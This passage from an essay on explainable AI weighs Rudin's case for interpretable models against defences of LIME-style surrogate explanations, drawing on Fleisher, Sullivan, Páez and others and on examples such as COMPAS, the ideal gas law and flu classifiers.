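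### The case against explaining black boxes

Rudin's argument has four steps:

1. If an explanation matched the black box on every input, it could replace the black box, and nobody would need the original.
2. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. The reader can't tell which ones, so she can't trust the explanation or the model it explains.
4. For high-stakes decisions, people should therefore use models that are interpretable from the start, which often costs little or no accuracy.

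The claim that a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere holds for a surrogate that imitates the whole black box, like TREPAN's tree, but a simple description of one region can be exactly right. In Amoukou and Brunel's function that switches at *x*₆ = 0, the output is *x*₁ + *x*₂ wherever *x*₆ is negative. That description is shorter than the full function and true of every input it covers, though it leaves out the other inputs.

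LIME's surrogate does make such claims, since it returns a number for any copy of the input. For the invented classifier and "This is not bad", the surrogate's output was too low for the full sentence. With both "not" and "bad" removed, its output is −0.15, which can't be a probability. Every number is wrong, but the signs of both words' weights are right, because deleting either word from the sentence lowers the classifier's output. A reader who wants only qualitative understanding can ignore the numbers and still learn something true from the signs.

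Rudin argues that readers can't trust an imperfect explanation, using the example of one that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time and is therefore wrong 10 percent of the time. This standard is strict, since doctors use tests with known error rates and allow for the errors. Her more persuasive argument is that agreement is the wrong measure, because a model can closely imitate another's predictions while using different features.

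Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. The model depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS doesn't seem to be linear, so race may have compensated for the linear model's poor fit.

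LIME is less prone to this error because it varies each feature independently, so a feature the black box doesn't use gets a weight of about zero. But this is true only of the model that LIME queries. Zhang and colleagues found that LIME consistently selected race when explaining a random forest trained to imitate COMPAS, so their result may not hold for COMPAS itself.

### What interpretable models cost

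Even if LIME's explanations are untrustworthy, a hospital can follow Rudin's advice only if an interpretable model performs about as well as the black box. Her evidence that one can is strongest for tables with meaningful columns. A list of three if-then rules, using only age, sex and the number of past offences, predicts arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as accurately as COMPAS does with more than 130 factors. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest run by the company FICO, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes. In her work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent.

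The comparison between the three rules and COMPAS shows that courts don't need COMPAS's secret formula, but it doesn't show that simple rules can match the best black box. By Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and it would be interpretable if its owner published it.

In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez describes a more direct comparison, on 165,000 decisions about whether to release defendants before trial. A rule based on age and previous failures to appear in court did as well as random forests that used 64 features. The same method was competitive in 22 other areas. But a decision tree for predicting diabetes did worse than the random forest from which researchers had extracted it.

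Rudin suggests a reason why accurate simple models might be common. Data sets are finite, so many models may fit the same data almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set, and the larger and more varied the set is, the more likely it is to include a simple model. She offers this as a theory and doesn't claim to have shown that it holds everywhere.

She has less evidence for images. Some networks classify birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts of training photographs, and they have been about as accurate as the black boxes they were built from. She gives no example of an interpretable model that generates text.

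The philosopher Will Fleisher, who replied to this kind of objection in 2022, agrees that people should prefer an interpretable model when it is equally accurate. Rudin accepts that explanations can expose faults. For example, one network for reading chest X-rays relied on the word "portable", which appeared on images from a certain type of machine. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have revealed this. Fleisher and Rudin disagree mainly about black boxes for which nobody has found an equally accurate substitute.

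### LIME's surrogate as an idealised model

An idealisation is a deliberate falsehood in a scientific model. The ideal gas law, *PV* = *nRT*, relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature by treating its molecules as if they didn't interact. Biologists explain why vampire bats share food with a model in which the population is infinite and bats reproduce asexually. Fleisher grants that LIME's surrogate works differently from the black box and sometimes disagrees with it. He argues that it can still give significant understanding, as these scientific models do despite differing from what they represent.

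He gives three signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not just a mistake:

- Simplification: it makes the model simple enough for people to understand.
- Flagging: it marks something that makes no difference. The gas law sets the effect of molecular interaction to zero. Competent users know that molecules do interact, so they realise that the interaction is unimportant here.
- Focus on a specific causal pattern: it removes some real influences so that others stand out. The infinite population of bats removes the effects of chance and shows how sharing pays off in the long run.

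These signs count in favour of a model only if it also succeeds in other ways, such as making accurate predictions, and even then they aren't proof. Fleisher finds all three signs in LIME, whose surrogate is linear, gives unimportant features a weight of zero, and concentrates on small changes to the input.

LIME clearly simplifies, although, as Fleisher concedes, a bad model can be simple too. It is less clear that LIME flags what is unimportant. If a patch of sky isn't highlighted, the reader can't tell whether the black box ignored it, LIME reached its limit of *K* patches, or LIME replaced the blue with almost the same blue. It is also doubtful that LIME focuses on small changes when it explains tables, because copies far from the input have considerable influence by default. Versions that draw their copies close to the input fit Fleisher's description better.

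Fleisher argues only that nothing in principle rules out good uses of LIME, and he accepts that they may be rare at present. In *Explainable AI, Disagreement, and Idealization* (2023), he calls the tendency of explanation methods to disagree one of their biggest problems.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that an explanation isn't faulty just because it is partly false, but she wants evidence that it distorts only what makes no difference. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. As a result, it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

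One of her tests for explanations is to remove features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box's decision stays the same:

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I_e$$

Here *b* is the black box, *X* is the full set of input features, *Iₑ* is the set of features that explanation *e* treats as irrelevant, and *Y* is any subset of *Iₑ*. For "This is not bad", a chart with bars for "not" and "bad" passes, because removing "This" and "is" leaves the probability at 0.9. A chart that shows only one of those words fails, because removing the other lowers the probability to 0.2.

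Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test to LIME. She suspected that LIME would often fail it, partly because other researchers have built classifiers designed so that LIME misses their most important feature. Anchors have to pass a similar test, but only with high probability.

### Knowing where a model fails

As Sullivan points out, people who use the gas law generally know enough physics to see where the idealisation lies. They can even calculate the error. For a real gas,

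$$\frac{PV}{nRT} = 1 + B\,\frac{n}{V} + C\left(\frac{n}{V}\right)^2 + \cdots$$

where *n*/*V* is the density, and *B* and *C* depend on the gas and its temperature. The ideal gas law keeps only the 1. In a thin gas the other terms are tiny. At high pressure they aren't, and physicists use a different equation.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, ask for similar knowledge from users of local approximations like LIME's. They compare these approximations with Newtonian physics, which is good enough for most everyday engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. A user has to know where an approximation is reliable, where it fails and where its behaviour is uncertain. Otherwise, they write, the approximation is at best incomprehensible and at worst misleading. LIME users usually know none of this, because the chart doesn't show how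 well the surrogate fits or where it applies. *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (2024) similarly notes that most surrogates in use lack rigorous assurances.

Adding the fit and the region to the chart would help, but wouldn't fully answer the objection. R-squared is a single figure for all the copies, so it doesn't show where the errors are. It can also fall as the weights become more accurate, as it did for the model that needed only one of two words. The region is hard to describe usefully, because most doctors don't know what a kernel width is and the copies may include impossible patients. Readers can also misinterpret the fit. In Dieber and Kirrane's interviews, four of six people who saw a low R-squared began to doubt the model's prediction instead of the explanation.

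Unlike physicists, however, someone running LIME can query the black box directly. For a chart with ten words, deleting each word in turn takes ten queries, compared with the 5,000 that LIME has already made. The chart could then show the actual effect of each deletion beside the word's bar. Each effect would be a simple, true statement with a clear scope. The reader would still depend on the surrogate for other inputs and for the effect of deleting several words together.

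Another remedy, Sullivan suggests, is to use several imperfect explanations together, as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But she acknowledges that nobody has a good rule for combining conflicting explanations, and that seeing several can confuse people.

### Whether understanding has to be true

Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim for understanding instead of explanation. Explanations in the traditional philosophical sense have to be true, and he thinks true explanations of a black box's decisions are unattainable. Understanding may be less demanding. Some philosophers hold that only its central claims have to be true. Catherine Elgin goes further, saying a model need only be "true enough" for its purpose.

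In one of Páez's examples, someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring doesn't understand why the house burned down. But in another, an engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, even though the theory is strictly false.

A LIME chart can resemble either case. If it gives headache a positive bar when headache counts against flu in this model, the doctor is like the person who blames vandals. If it has the right features and signs and only the numbers are off, she is more like the engineer. The features and signs are the central claims for qualitative understanding, so both the moderate view and Elgin's would accept the second chart and reject the first. The philosophers' disagreement about truth therefore matters less here than whether the signs are right.

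Páez accepts simplified models but is sceptical of LIME, because it relates inputs to outputs without showing how the model works. He compares relying on this kind of understanding to trusting an oracle. In his later paper, he argues that changing inputs one at a time gives users only piecemeal correlations, and that they need a simple model of the whole system, such as a small decision tree, to reason about new cases. He is right that learning what "not" does in one review doesn't show what it does in another. But his decision tree is also a surrogate, and it has to be accurate over a much wider range of inputs than LIME's surrogate does.

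*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) applies the objection about falsehood to interpretable models. These models simplify the world, as a surrogate simplifies a black box, and people still find them useful. This is a good reply to anyone who rejects LIME only because it is partly false. But a judge who uses a three-rule list knows exactly how it reaches its answer, and only has to ask whether the answer is right about the defendant. If she uses a black box with LIME, she also has to ask whether the explanation describes the black box correctly.

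Peters (2024) argues in *Living with Uncertainty* that LIME and SHAP can sometimes give the kind of reasons that a human expert, such as a neuroradiologist, gives in a report. Hospitals use such reports without a complete account of what happened in the radiologist's brain. But wrong reasons don't help anyone judge the decision, whether they come from a person or from LIME.

### Feeling that one understands

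Critics also worry that explanations make people think they understand a model when they don't. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) describes their charge that such explanations are "fool's gold" and give only "ersatz" understanding.

Suppose two doctors use different flu models, and each has a patient with sneezing and a headache. One model predicts flu only if both symptoms are present, and the other predicts it if either is. If LIME gives the doctors the same chart, as it did for two such models given a two-word text, both conclude with equal confidence that their model wouldn't have predicted flu without the headache. Only the doctor whose model requires both symptoms is right. The other can't discover her mistake from the chart or from her feeling that she understands the model, but a single query to the model would reveal it.

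In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining understanding by what people can do. Fleisher and Páez also connect understanding with abilities. By this standard, the mistaken doctor doesn't understand her model's prediction, however clear it seems to her. Hase and Bansal's students may have been in a similar position when they rated LIME highly for text, where it had no clear benefit.

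This mistake can be worse than admitted ignorance, because a doctor who knows she doesn't understand a prediction has a reason to investigate it. Rudin shows how easily such a mistake can happen with images. For one photograph of a dog, maps of the areas that mattered to a network looked almost the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". Someone who saw only the husky map would probably think the network had recognised the dog. LIME users can guard against this by asking for explanations of several classes, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for their guitar photograph.
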